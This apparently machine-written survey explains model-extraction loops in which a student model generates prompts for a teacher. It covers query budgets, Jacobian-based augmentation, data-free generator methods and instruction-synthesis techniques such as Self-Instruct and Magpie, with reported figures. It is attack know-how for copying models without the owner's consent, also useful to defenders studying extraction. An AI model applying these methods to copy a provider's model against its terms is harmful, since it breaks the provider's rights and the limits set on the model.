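# Using a student model to generate prompts for its teacher in model extraction

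## Model extraction and the loop in which the student writes the prompts

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model through its query interface without its owner's consent. The copier, who cannot see the model's parameters, sends it inputs, records the outputs and trains a second model to reproduce them. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), researchers in 2016 copied linear models, decision trees and shallow neural networks with a moderate number of queries. Researchers later targeted image classifiers, text classifiers and then large language models, which many companies offer only as a service that takes a prompt and returns text.

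One form of extraction runs as a loop. The partly trained copy helps produce the next prompts, the original model answers them, and the copy trains again on the larger collection of prompts and answers.

The original is the teacher and the copy is the student. Security papers often write "victim" or "target" for the teacher and "surrogate", "substitute" or "clone" for the student. Distillation is the wider term: it covers any training of one model on another's outputs, with or without permission. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, define the task formally. The copier has access to a teacher T and a query budget, which is the number of answers they may collect. They send prompts x₁ to x_N, keep the pairs (xᵢ, T(xᵢ)), and look for the student S that minimises the total loss

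Σᵢ L(S(xᵢ), T(xᵢ)),

where L measures how far the student's output lies from the teacher's. For text, L is usually the average of −log p over the tokens (words or word fragments) of the teacher's answer, where p is the probability that the student gives to each token after the prompt and the tokens before it. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula, so the student learns the teacher's mistakes along with everything else.

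Researchers therefore keep two measures of success separate. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) defines them for classifiers. Accuracy is the probability that the student's output is correct, and fidelity is the probability that it matches the teacher's output, right or wrong. If a teacher gets 90 of 100 exam questions right, a student that reproduces all 100 answers has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy, while a student that corrects only the ten mistakes has 90% fidelity and 100% accuracy. Someone who wants a cheap working model cares about accuracy, while someone who wants a private copy for rehearsing attacks on the teacher needs fidelity. Long free-text answers hardly ever match exactly, so studies of language models often measure exact agreement on test questions with short answers.

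### Why prompts are the scarce input

The teacher supplies answers, but someone has to choose the prompts, and the interface reveals the teacher's behaviour only on the prompts it receives. Coverage is the share of the teacher's relevant behaviour that the collected prompts elicit. The student has no answers to learn from for the rest of that behaviour, so it must generalise from the answers it has. For example, a thousand questions about how contracts are formed may teach the student very little about how contracts end.

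In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction*, Jagielski and colleagues assumed that the copier could gather natural, unlabelled inputs, and warned that learning-based extraction is hard without them. Their test used 1.3 million public images to copy a classifier trained on a billion. They guessed that progress in generative models would remove the need to collect such inputs. This has largely happened for text, since a language model can write questions as well as answer them.

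Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models*, describe a move from labelling to expansion. In labelling, the teacher answers existing prompts, so their number and variety limit the result. In expansion, a model generates new prompts from a few examples. Self-Instruct, an early expansion method, started with 175 hand-written instructions, showed some of them to a language model as examples, and added the new instructions it wrote to the pool for the next pass. A later project applied the method to a stronger OpenAI model and obtained 52,000 training examples. Expansion can also start from a smaller seed set. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) describes a run of the extraction method QEDKS that turns three seed queries into 498 queries built from templates and 499 follow-ups to the teacher's answers. Together with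 the seeds, these use up a budget of 1,000 queries.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) argues that carefully designed prompts are hard to produce at scale, so it gives the copier two budgets. The query budget counts calls to the teacher, and the data budget counts distinct prompts. A copier with more calls than prompts can send the same prompt several times and keep the best answer, while one with more prompts than calls has to choose which prompts to send. Computation on the copier's own machines counts against neither budget. Much of the loop's appeal is that a student that writes usable prompts lets the copier replace some of the work of designing them with this local computation.

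*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) proposes a defence against extraction, but first measures extraction without it, in an experiment that shows how much the choice of prompts matters. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the student was an open model with eight billion parameters, and each procedure for choosing prompts had a budget of 500 queries on medicine. With randomly chosen questions, the student's agreement with the teacher on medical exam questions was 47.2%. With questions picked from a fixed pool because the student was unsure about them, it rose to 55.1%. A third procedure followed up on terms from the teacher's previous answers, again favouring those the student was unsure about, and reached 62.3%. The procedures differ in more than one respect, so the fifteen-point gap between the lowest and highest figures cannot be attributed to any single rule.

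### The five steps

In this example of the loop, somebody wants a student that answers questions on contract law, and has 50 questions to start with. The numbers are invented.

1. The copier assembles the seed prompts. One of the 50 might ask whether an acceptance that arrives late still forms a contract.
2. The teacher answers them, and each question with its answer becomes a training pair.
3. The student trains on the 50 pairs. It now copes with offer and acceptance but does badly on damages, which only two of the seeds mention.
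4. The student writes new prompts, or its mistakes guide another model that writes them. Say this produces 200 candidates, many of them about damages.
5. A filter discards duplicates, garbled questions and questions about other branches of law. If 120 survive, the teacher answers those, the collection grows from 50 pairs to 170, and the student trains again before the process returns to step 4.

A round is one pass of producing prompts, collecting answers and retraining. At this pace the collection holds 530 pairs after five rounds, the first of which uses only the seeds. The legal test in *Let Them Steal* used a similar number. Dai and Dong gave their student 500 answers from GPT-4.1, collected with the procedure that follows up terms in earlier answers. The student and GPT-4.1 then agreed on 41.5% of the questions in CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice test about the holdings of court decisions.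 They agreed on 28.4% of a test of arithmetic over financial reports, against the 62.3% in medicine, so fidelity with this many answers varies widely by subject.

Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm for one version of the loop in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*. The student answers questions from a seed set, a selection rule picks 1,000 of them, the teacher produces a new question and answer from each, and the new pairs join those from all earlier rounds. The student then returns to its original parameters and trains on the whole collection. Only the dataset therefore carries over between rounds, and the student's updated parameters matter only for choosing what to collect. Across four sets of mathematics and logic problems, this gave better students than generating the same number of examples in one batch beforehand. The result is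 fairly direct evidence that consulting the student is worthwhile, though seed questions with known answers were available from the start.

### Who writes the next prompt

Step 4 leaves open where the text of the new prompt comes from, and published methods settle this in three ways.

In the simplest arrangement, the student writes the prompt itself. The contract-law student would draft its own question on damages and send it to the teacher. *Socratic Students* (Ambati, Niu and colleagues, 2025) studies how a student can learn to ask such questions in a cooperative setting. A small student works on a mathematics or programming problem and may ask five questions of a much larger teacher, which is told not to give away the final answer. The researchers sample several questions at each turn, try each one on the teacher, and train the student to prefer the question after which it solves the problem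 most often. They argue that in tutoring or medical diagnosis "knowing what to ask is the central bottleneck". The student uses the teacher's replies during the conversation but trains on its own best questions, never on those replies, so the work bears only indirectly on extraction.

The student's errors or uncertainty determine the subject of a student-steered prompt, but a different model writes it. In an algorithm from Microsoft, Kessler and colleagues give the teacher a question that the student found hard and ask for a new one like it. This works because when the examples were hard for the student, the teacher's new questions were on average hard for it too. If the student gave a wrong answer to a contract law question about damages, the teacher would receive that question as an example for writing more questions about damages. Dai and Dong test a variant in which a separate generator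 receives the student's recent training loss and writes questions about whatever the student fits worst.

The student can also have no part in choosing the prompts. In *MapSteal* (Li, Zhang and Dong, 2026), the teacher suggests what to ask about next. Each reply contains an answer, an explanation and a few related topics, and a fixed program turns the acceptable topics into questions. A question about diagnosing multiple sclerosis might lead to one about diagnosing it during pregnancy. The student is trained once, after all the answers have been collected, so the process is recursive but does not loop through the student. *MapSteal* leaves the student out because its mistakes may be a poor guide to what to ask next. In a preliminary medical test, the student got 179 questions wrong but answered 129 of them correctly after they were independently reworded. A wrong answer about damages may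 likewise reflect the wording of the question more than a gap in the student's knowledge of the law.

These arrangements use the query budget differently. A question from the student requires one answer from the teacher if the student asks it only once, but the training method in *Socratic Students* tries several questions per turn and so requires more answers. In Kessler and colleagues' scheme, the teacher generates twice for each new pair, once for the question and once for the answer. MapSteal obtains the answer and the next directions in a single call. In practice, methods also mix the arrangements. For example, the strongest procedure in the medical experiment above took topics from the teacher's answers and used the student's uncertainty to set priorities.

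### Names for the loop

"Iterative synthetic amplification" describes the process reasonably well, but it is not a settled term, and a reader who searches for it will miss most of the relevant work. Kessler and colleagues use "iterative synthetic data generation". Surveys of distillation classify the production of new prompts as data augmentation, and "dataset augmentation" goes back to the extraction of image classifiers, where a 2017 attack used Jacobian-based augmentation. "Data-free model extraction" means that the copier has no natural inputs and trains a generator to make them. "Active learning" is the older and broader name for using a model's uncertainty to choose which examples to get answers for, and active distillation applies that idea to a teacher's outputs. "Adversarial distillation" usually refers to a search for prompts on which the student does much worse than the teacher.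 These labels overlap. For example, Jagielski and colleagues list the 2017 attack as active learning, although it generates its own inputs.

### Permitted distillation and extraction

The five steps are the same whether or not the teacher's owner consents. A company that distils its own large model into a small one, or has a contract to use someone else's, is doing ordinary engineering. Kessler and colleagues present their algorithm as this kind of work, a way to get good small models from fewer examples. Without the owner's consent, the procedure is extraction, and Dai and Dong treat closely related steps as an attack to defend against.

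For commercial models, the terms of use set out what is allowed. OpenAI's *Business Terms* prohibit "model extraction or stealing attacks" and, in a separate clause, the use of output to develop AI models that compete with the company's products. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* contains the second prohibition "except for a Permitted Exception", so a customer's contract can allow such use. The consumer version, OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, also prohibits automatic extraction of data or output. Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, written for schools, bar customers from training competing AI models "except as expressly approved by Anthropic", and ConductAtlas' *Provision record* reproduces the same wording from the company's general commercial terms.

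Most of these clauses depend on whether the customer competes with the provider, which leaves some cases unclear. A law firm that trains the contract-law student for its own staff may not be building a competing product, although the separate rules on extraction and automated collection could still apply. If the firm sells the student as a legal assistant, the case against it becomes much stronger, even though the prompts are the same. Libon and colleagues list enforcement of the terms among providers' existing defences, along with rate limits and monitoring of coordinated activity. Enforcement became more important in practice with the large campaigns that providers reported in 2026.

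## The first loops: copying image classifiers with synthetic queries

The loop is older than today's commercial language models. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers developed versions of it to copy image classifiers, which assign each picture one class from a fixed list. The accuracy figures from this work are a poor guide to current systems, but several ideas for reducing the number of queries date from this period.

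### Stepping along the student's gradient

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, wanted to fool a classifier that they could only query. They used adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them but a person would not. Computing such an alteration normally requires the model's parameters, but an alteration that fools one model often fools another model for the same task. The researchers therefore trained a student, computed the alterations on it, and sent the altered images to the teacher.

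Their loop starts from a small seed set of images. The teacher returns only its top class for each one, and the student trains on these labels. The copier then computes the student's Jacobian, a table of derivatives that shows how each output changes with each input value. The row that matters for an image x is the one for the class that the teacher assigned to x. The copier takes the sign of every entry in this row, multiplies it by a step size λ, and adds the result to the image. If Dᵨ is the collection after ρ rounds, T(x) the teacher's label and J(x) the student's Jacobian, the update is

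Dᵨ₊₁ = { x + λ · sgn(J(x)[T(x)]) : x ∈ Dᵨ } ∪ Dᵨ.

Papernot and colleagues set λ to 0.1, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A pixel at 0.4 moves to 0.5 if a higher value would raise the student's score for the class, and to 0.3 if a higher value would lower the score. The teacher labels the new images, and the student trains from scratch on both old and new images. The researchers called this procedure Jacobian-based augmentation, and reasoned that the student needs more examples in the directions in which the output varies most. They also tried random noise as queries, but students trained on it did not learn the task.

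Their main target was a digit classifier, about 95% accurate, that the company MetaMind trained and hosted. The researchers trained one student from a seed set of 150 images from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, and another from 100 digits they wrote on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds, the MNIST student classified 81.20% of the test digits correctly, and the trackpad student classified 67.00% correctly. The trackpad run used 6,400 queries.

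Neither student classified digits well, but the researchers were aiming for decision boundaries close to the teacher's rather than for accuracy. Decision boundaries are the places where a small change to the image changes the predicted class. The researchers tested closeness indirectly, by computing adversarial examples on each student and showing them to the teacher, MetaMind's classifier. It misclassified 84.24% of those from the MNIST student and 78.72% of those from the trackpad student. In a second experiment, on traffic signs, adversarial examples from a student with 60% accuracy fooled the teacher about as often as, or more often than, those from students with 71%, so a student can be useful for attacking its teacher well before it is accurate enough to replace it.

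### Slowing the growth in queries

Each round steps every image once and so doubles the collection. Starting from n seeds, the copier has made n·2^ρ queries after ρ rounds, since the teacher needs to label each image only once. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, slowed this growth with reservoir sampling, a standard way to draw a fixed number of items at random from a list of any length. The first σ rounds double the collection as before. In every later round, the copier draws κ images and steps only those, which brings the total to

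n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ).

Three rounds of doubling turn 100 seeds into a collection of 800. If κ is 400, the next three rounds bring it to 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000, while continued doubling would give 1,600, 3,200 and 6,400. After ten rounds in total, the collection would be 3,600 with κ at 400 and 102,400 with continued doubling.

The same paper's second change was to reverse the sign of λ every few rounds. Repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of the permitted range, where the program has to clip them. A negative step also lowers the student's score for the teacher's class, so it can move an image towards a boundary instead of away from it. The researchers measured fidelity after nine rounds, with neural networks as both student and teacher. The student matched 78.01% of the teacher's labels under the original method and 89.28% with sign reversal. Adding reservoir sampling lowered the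 match to 82.90%, which was still higher than under the original method and took far fewer queries.

A more serious limit is that every new image is derived from a seed. In *MAZE*, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) ran six rounds of Jacobian-based augmentation from 100 seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The student reached 25.11% accuracy, against 92.26% for the teacher. They attribute such results partly to new images staying too similar to the seeds. (Such queries also form a recognisable pattern, and researchers built a detector called PRADA to find them.) The comparison is somewhat unfair, because six rounds from 100 seeds gave only 6,400 queries, while their own method used 30 million. Still, they found that further rounds brought no improvement. The number of seeds may matter a good deal. Their student for traffic signs reached only 12.80%, while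 Papernot and colleagues had reached 71% on the same dataset with 1,000 seeds.

### A generator in place of the seeds

In data-free extraction, the generator is a second network that turns random numbers into images for the teacher to label. Kariyappa and colleagues published one such method, MAZE, in 2020, and *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) introduced another, usually called DFME. The idea came from permitted distillation, where engineers sometimes have the teacher's parameters but no longer have its training data.

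The generator G and the student S train against each other. If z is a list of random numbers and L measures the distance between two outputs, the objective is

min over S, max over G, of E_z [ L( T(G(z)), S(G(z)) ) ].

Training with the disagreement objective adjusts the generator to increase the average distance between the teacher's and student's outputs, and adjusts the student to reduce it. Once the student matches the teacher on one kind of image, those images no longer produce a large distance, so the generator shifts to others. The queries therefore depend on what the current student gets wrong, much like the student-steered prompts in the language-model loop.

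The difficulty is that training the generator requires a gradient, and part of that gradient runs through the teacher, whose parameters the copier does not have. MAZE and DFME estimate it by making extra queries. The copier sends an image x, moves it a tiny distance ε in a random direction u, sends it again, and records how much the disagreement L has changed. With m random directions and d input values, the estimate is

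(1/m) Σᵢ d · [ L(x + εuᵢ) − L(x) ] / ε · uᵢ.

Here L(x) is the disagreement on image x. A generator has millions of parameters, too many to probe this way, but a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values. Both methods therefore estimate the gradient for the image, then calculate the rest of the generator's gradient exactly, which is possible because the copier owns the generator.

These estimates use up much of the query budget. MAZE probes ten directions, so each image used to train the generator takes 11 queries. Another five go to training the student, which leaves the generator using 69% of the budget. Truong and colleagues found that a single direction was enough. The estimate is very inaccurate, but it always points towards more disagreement. When they reversed it at random half of the time, the student never got above 20% accuracy. The student needed about 10 million queries to reach 85%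 accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one direction, and 20 million with ten.

The students were much more accurate than those from Jacobian-based augmentation. On CIFAR-10, MAZE reached 89.85% accuracy with 30 million queries. DFME reached 88.1% with 20 million, while its teacher scored 95.5%. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, DFME needed only 2 million queries to reach 95.2%, one point below its teacher. When the generator had 100 of the teacher's training images to imitate, Kariyappa and colleagues needed 2 to 24 times fewer queries for the same accuracy.

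The methods are also fragile. When Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce MAZE without its original code, their best student reached 45.6% accuracy with 20 million queries. Their own method fell from 88.1% to 76.7% when they used MAZE's measure of disagreement, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' class probabilities. They argue that its gradient becomes too small as the student approaches the teacher, so they use the sum of absolute differences between the models' raw scores instead. Their query counts exclude the runs they needed to find good settings, so a first attempt would take more queries.

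Even without those runs, 20 million queries is a very large number for copying a classifier of this kind, given that all of CIFAR-10 contains only 60,000 images. *DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023) estimated that so many queries could cost up to $100,000 on a commercial service, which would defeat the purpose of copying the model.

### Taking the teacher out of the generator's training

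The obvious way to reduce queries was to use the student's gradients instead of querying the teacher for its own. The student is a rough copy of the teacher, and the copier can compute the student's gradients exactly, without any queries. *ES Attack* (Yuan, Ding and colleagues, 2020) first trains the student on random noise that the teacher has labelled. The copier then draws a random list of class probabilities, for example 60% cat and 40% dog, and adjusts a noisy image until the student's output is close to that list. The teacher labels a batch of these images, the student trains on them, and the copier uses the improved student to make the next batch.

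*IDEAL* (Zhang, Chen and Lyu, 2022) trains a generator against the student in a similar way. It draws a class at random and adjusts the generator so that the student confidently assigns the generated images to that class. A second term in the objective keeps the classes balanced. The method queries the teacher once for each finished image. Because long training would fit the generator to the student's peculiarities, each round trains a new generator for only five steps. Reusing the previous round's generator lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 68.82% to 55.32%.

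IDEAL therefore sends images that the student is sure about, whereas the disagreement objective targets the student's errors. IDEAL's approach may work because a poorly trained student is often confidently wrong, and the teacher's label then corrects a large error.

DisGUIDE, the method of Rosenthal and colleagues, keeps the idea of disagreement but measures it between two students. Both train on the same images and labels, starting from different random parameters, and the generator learns to produce images on which their outputs differ. If two students give different answers, at least one must differ from the teacher. Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, developed the same idea and state it as an inequality:

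‖S₁(x) − S₂(x)‖ ≤ ‖S₁(x) − T(x)‖ + ‖S₂(x) − T(x)‖.

Computing the left side needs no queries, and a large value guarantees that the right side is large too. But the right side can also be large when the left side is small, because two students can give the same wrong answer. Training would then not push the generator back to that input. Rosenthal and colleagues mention this risk but did not observe it in their experiments.

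Avoiding gradient estimates also helps when the teacher returns only its top class. A tiny change to an image shifts the class probabilities slightly but rarely changes the top class, so a gradient estimated from labels alone contains almost no information. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) handles this case by training the generator on unrelated images, so that its output at least resembles pictures. DisGUIDE does not need such images, and with 8 million label-only queries on CIFAR-10 it reached 87.93% accuracy, against 84.51% for the 2022 method.

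### Accuracy and query counts

The table gives results on CIFAR-10. The teachers and training settings differ somewhat, so small gaps mean little.

| Method | Run by | Teacher returns | Queries | Student accuracy | Teacher accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE | Kariyappa and colleagues | probabilities | 30 million | 89.85% | 92.26% |
| DFME | Truong and colleagues | probabilities | 20 million | 88.1% | 95.5% |
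| Dual Student | Beetham and colleagues | probabilities | up to 20 million | 91.34% | 95.5% |
| DisGUIDE | Rosenthal and colleagues | probabilities | 20 million | 94.02% | 95.54% |
| DFME | Beetham and colleagues | top class only | 20 million | 68.40% | 95.5% |
| DisGUIDE | Rosenthal and colleagues | top class only | 8 million | 87.93% | 95.54% |
| IDEAL | Zhang and colleagues | top class only | 250,000 | 68.82% | 93.85% |

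DisGUIDE matched DFME's 88.1% accuracy with 3.13 million queries, less than a sixth of the number DFME used. *MisGUIDE* (2024), a paper about a defence, reports accuracies close to the original figures without the defence, 88.4% for DFME and 94.2% for DisGUIDE.

IDEAL reduces the number of queries even further, but how much depends on the comparison. Zhang and colleagues report that DFME reached 37.91% accuracy with the same 250,000 label-only queries. DFME is a weak baseline here because it was designed for probabilities. A fairer comparison is with Beetham and colleagues, who adapted DFME's loss function to labels and got 68.40% with 20 million queries. IDEAL reached about the same accuracy with one eightieth as many. Its students are still far less accurate than their teachers on photographs, although the method passed 98% on a digit classifier hosted by Microsoft after 10,000 queries.

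Disagreement alone is not enough when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100, Beetham and colleagues' student reached 9.77% from labels alone. DisGUIDE reached 58.72% with 10 million queries and the same types of network. Its objective includes a term that rewards variety among the classes, and its students train repeatedly on stored answers, which requires no new queries. Other settings differed too, but Beetham and colleagues attribute their weaker results on CIFAR-100 to the lack of such a term. *CaBaGe* (2024) later addressed this problem by combining several generators and balancing the classes they produce.

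### From images to text

Testing candidate queries on the student before sending them to the teacher also works for text. Two students can disagree about a contract question just as they can about a photograph, and measuring their disagreement doesn't require a gradient. The fixed number of questions per round in Kessler and colleagues' algorithm limits growth in the same way as κ in reservoir sampling. The questions also need to be balanced across subjects, because a contract-law student that always generates questions about its weakest subject might cover only damages, just as an image generator can drift towards a few classes.

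The gradient step does not work directly on text, because text is discrete. Changing a pixel from 0.4 to 0.5 still leaves an image, but no word lies a tenth of the way from "breach" to "waiver". Language models represent words as lists of numbers, and a copier can compute gradients for those lists. But a small step from one word's list usually produces a list that matches no word, and the teacher accepts only text. Estimating gradients by repeated queries fails for a similar reason, since replacing even one word is a large change. Loops for text therefore usually have a language model write whole prompts.

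The query counts do not carry over to language models either. The image students started from random parameters and got at most a hundred numbers from each answer. A language-model student has already trained on a lot of text, and each answer may contain several paragraphs of explanation. This helps explain why a few hundred queries made a difference in Dai and Dong's medical experiment, although the experiment measured only a narrow part of what the teacher could do.

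Prompts also probably can't be as strange as the images were. Rosenthal and colleagues note that DisGUIDE's images look nothing like the photographs on which the teacher trained. The images still work because a classifier returns a class for any grid of pixels, and that class shows which side of a boundary the image is on. How well this works depends on the task. Truong and colleagues copied a house-number classifier to 84% accuracy with completely random inputs, but their student reached only 37.2% when they sent images of handwritten digits to the CIFAR-10 teacher. Kariyappa and colleagues' student for CIFAR-10 learned essentially nothing from noise. Text is probably closer to the CIFAR-10 case. A chatbot that receives a string of random words will often ask what the user meant, and a student trained on thousands of such replies would mainly learn to ask for clarification.

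## How a language-model student writes new prompts

For some services, text queries can be much stranger than those in the chatbot example. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied services built on BERT, a language model whose parameters Google had published, using students that also started from BERT. The researchers queried each teacher with words drawn at random from Wikipedia's vocabulary, and separately with real Wikipedia text. In the question-answering tasks, even the real passages came with nonsensical questions, which a program made by drawing words from the passage, putting a word such as "what" in front and adding a question mark.

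| Task | Queries | Teacher | Student, random words | Student, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence | 67,349 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Finding an answer in a passage (F1) | 87,599 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 9,427 | 76.1% | did not learn | 66.8% |

F1 gives partial credit for words shared with the correct answer. In the yes/no task, always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%, so even the Wikipedia student had learned little.

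More natural text mainly reduced the number of queries needed. On the task of finding answers in a passage, the student trained on random words needed ten times as many queries to reach 85.8, about what the Wikipedia student scored. One likely reason is that a teacher's answers to nonsense depend partly on chance in its training. Krishna and colleagues trained five teachers that differed only in their random starting point. The five gave similar answers to real test questions (90.4 F1 between pairs), but agreed much less on the Wikipedia queries (53.0) and the random words (41.2). Queries on which the teachers agreed also produced better students.

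These results depended on the student's language pretraining. A smaller network without BERT's pretraining scored 79.5 when trained on the teacher's answers to real questions, but only 55.9 when trained on its answers to random words. The results also depended on the teacher having to answer every question. When Krishna and colleagues used a teacher that could label questions unanswerable, it gave that label to 97.2% of the random-word queries. The resulting student scored 26.6 on answerable questions, against 82.1 for the teacher. Nonsense prompts probably work poorly on chatbots too, so a loop that targets one needs prompts that make sense. Published methods get a language model to write them in three main ways.

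### Continuing a list of examples

A language model continues the text it receives, so a list of tasks will usually lead it to write another task. This is called few-shot generation, and *Self-Instruct* is the best-known version. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, six from the seed set and two that it had written itself. GPT-3 then wrote an answer for each new instruction, along with an input if the instruction needed one, such as a paragraph to summarise. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on the collection, so the same model was the writer, the teacher and the student.

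GPT-3 could hardly follow instructions at the time. Its answers to 119 unfamiliar tasks scored 6.8 out of 100 for overlap with reference answers, and training it on examples it had written raised the score to 39.9. One of the researchers reviewed 200 of these examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct. GPT-3 was evidently much better at writing tasks than at solving them. This is encouraging for a weak student in an extraction loop, which only has to write the prompts.

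Wang and colleagues also had a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, answer the prompts that GPT-3 had written, and trained GPT-3 on the new answers. Human reviewers rated this version 10% better than the version trained on GPT-3's own answers. This is an early case of a student writing prompts for a stronger teacher, but there was only one round, because GPT-3 wrote all the prompts before any training. They also warned that Self-Instruct might work best with large models and might favour tasks that are common in the model's training text. A student model learning contract law might therefore write many questions about late deliveries and few about unusual kinds of guarantee.

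In Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023), the teacher, text-davinci-003, generated both the instructions and the answers for 52,000 examples. The student, Meta's seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, only trained on them.

### Making a prompt harder or broader

A model can also rewrite an existing prompt. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced a procedure called Evol-Instruct, which has five ways to make a prompt harder:

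- add a constraint
- ask for more depth
- replace general concepts with specific ones
- require more steps of reasoning
- add complicated input, such as a table or code

For example, "Does a late acceptance form a contract?" could become a question about an acceptance that arrives late because of a postal strike. A sixth operation broadens the collection by writing a new, rarer prompt in the same field. The program picks one of the six at random each time, so only about one rewrite in six is meant to do this.

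ChatGPT rewrote the instructions and answered them, and LLaMA 7B was again the student. Four rounds of rewriting turned Alpaca's 52,000 instructions into 250,000 and took 624,000 calls to ChatGPT, or three per instruction in each round, presumably to rewrite, check and answer. If the student did the rewriting and checking, the teacher would only have to answer.

*Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (Hui, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether small models write worse prompts than large ones by running Evol-Instruct with writers of about 8 billion and about 70 billion parameters. A separate model, Qwen-2.5-72B, answered all the prompts, so differences between the students came from the prompts alone. The small writers usually gave better results. When the student was Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the 70-billion-parameter writer with the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B raised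 the student's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 64.2% to 67.1%. Its score on a measure of instruction following rose from 34.6% to 38.5%, but its score on one of two coding tests fell from 51.2% to 48.8%.

Hui and colleagues attribute the small writer's advantage to its less predictable wording. The large models put more probability on their first choice of each word, so their prompts varied less. But the small writer also made prompts harder more quickly. By the third round, Qwen-2.5-72B rated nearly 70% of the small writer's general instructions "very hard", and the student became worse at coding and following instructions. *WizardLM* had tried to prevent such a jump by limiting most rewrites to 10 to 20 extra words. In a separate test with students of different sizes, the two smallest, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, followed instructions slightly better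 after training on the large writer's prompts than on the small writer's. A weak writer can therefore produce prompts that are too hard for a weak student to learn from.

*Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators* (2024) supports the same conclusion. It found no strong linear relationship between how well a model solves problems and how much other models improve after training on data it generates. However, the generated data in those tests could include answers as well as prompts.

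### Sampling the user's turn

Chat models train on conversations in a fixed template, with markers that show where each turn begins and ends. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave such a model only the part of the template that comes before a user's message, and the model wrote a message that a user might send. The method needs no example prompts or instruction to write questions. Repeating it with random sampling produces many different prompts.

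Two chat versions of Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each wrote prompts and answered its own. The students started from the 8-billion-parameter base model, which had not yet been trained to chat. On four processors, the 8-billion-parameter chat model took 1.55 hours to write three million prompts and another 50 hours to answer them.

Magpie's method suits a student better than a commercial teacher because the copier controls the chat template of a model on their own machine, whereas a typical chat service adds the template's markers itself and requires a message between them. But the student must already be trained on the template, so a base model would need some chat training first. The prompts would also reflect the conversations in the student's training data, which may not match the teacher's abilities. In *Magpie*, more than half the prompts that the 70-billion-parameter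 model wrote were requests for information, and the small share of reasoning problems left the models trained on these prompts weak at mathematics.

Using a larger model to write the prompts helped less than one might expect. Xu and colleagues measured how often an automated judge preferred a student's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, adjusting for length. Students trained on 300,000 unfiltered examples scored 22.0% with the 8-billion-parameter writer and 21.7% with the 70-billion-parameter writer. After filtering, the scores were 22.7% and 25.1%. Each writer also supplied the answers, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the prompts from that of the answers.

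The choice of method made a larger difference. The researchers ran Self-Instruct with the same 8-billion-parameter model and took 100,000 examples from each method. The student scored 20.2% when trained on Magpie's examples and 7.2% on Self-Instruct's. They found that most of the Self-Instruct prompts followed the patterns of the seeds, which suggests that a small model imitates its seeds too closely. The two methods also produced answers differently, which may explain part of the gap.

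Changing only the answering model also had a large effect. When Qwen2-7B answered prompts that the 8-billion Llama model had written, the score fell by a third, from 22.7% to 15.0%. This gives a copier a reason to want answers from a strong teacher. It is also hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' conclusion that Magpie depends little on which model answers. They based that conclusion on the fact that the student still beat those trained on the public datasets they had chosen for comparison.

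The table shows which model did each job.

| Study | Writer | Answering model | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, main test | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | GPT-3 |
| Wang and colleagues, new answers | GPT-3 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3 |
| Stanford CRFM | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 | LLaMA 7B |
| *WizardLM* | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | LLaMA 7B |
| Hui and colleagues | small or large chat models | Qwen-2.5-72B | six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters |
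| Xu and colleagues | Llama 3 chat model, 8B or 70B | same as writer | Llama 3 base model, 8B |

### Filtering before the teacher sees a prompt

A model that writes thousands of prompts will repeat itself and produce some that make no sense. Discarding these prompts saves queries only if the filter can catch them before they are sent to the teacher.

Self-Instruct removes near-duplicates with ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both prompts in the same order, allowing gaps. If this sequence has c words and the prompts have m and n words, the usual balanced version of the score is

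2c / (m + n).

Wang and colleagues kept a new instruction only if its overlap score with every instruction already in the pool was below 0.7. For example, "Explain how a court calculates damages for breach of contract" and "Explain how a court calculates damages for breach of a lease" have 10 and 11 words and share a sequence of nine, so they score 18/21, or 0.86, and the filter discards the second. A lawyer might want both, since leases can have their own rules. "What compensation can a buyer claim when the seller fails to deliver?" and "How much money does a purchaser get if goods never arrive?" share only the word "a", so they score 0.09 and both stay in the pool, although they mean nearly the same thing.

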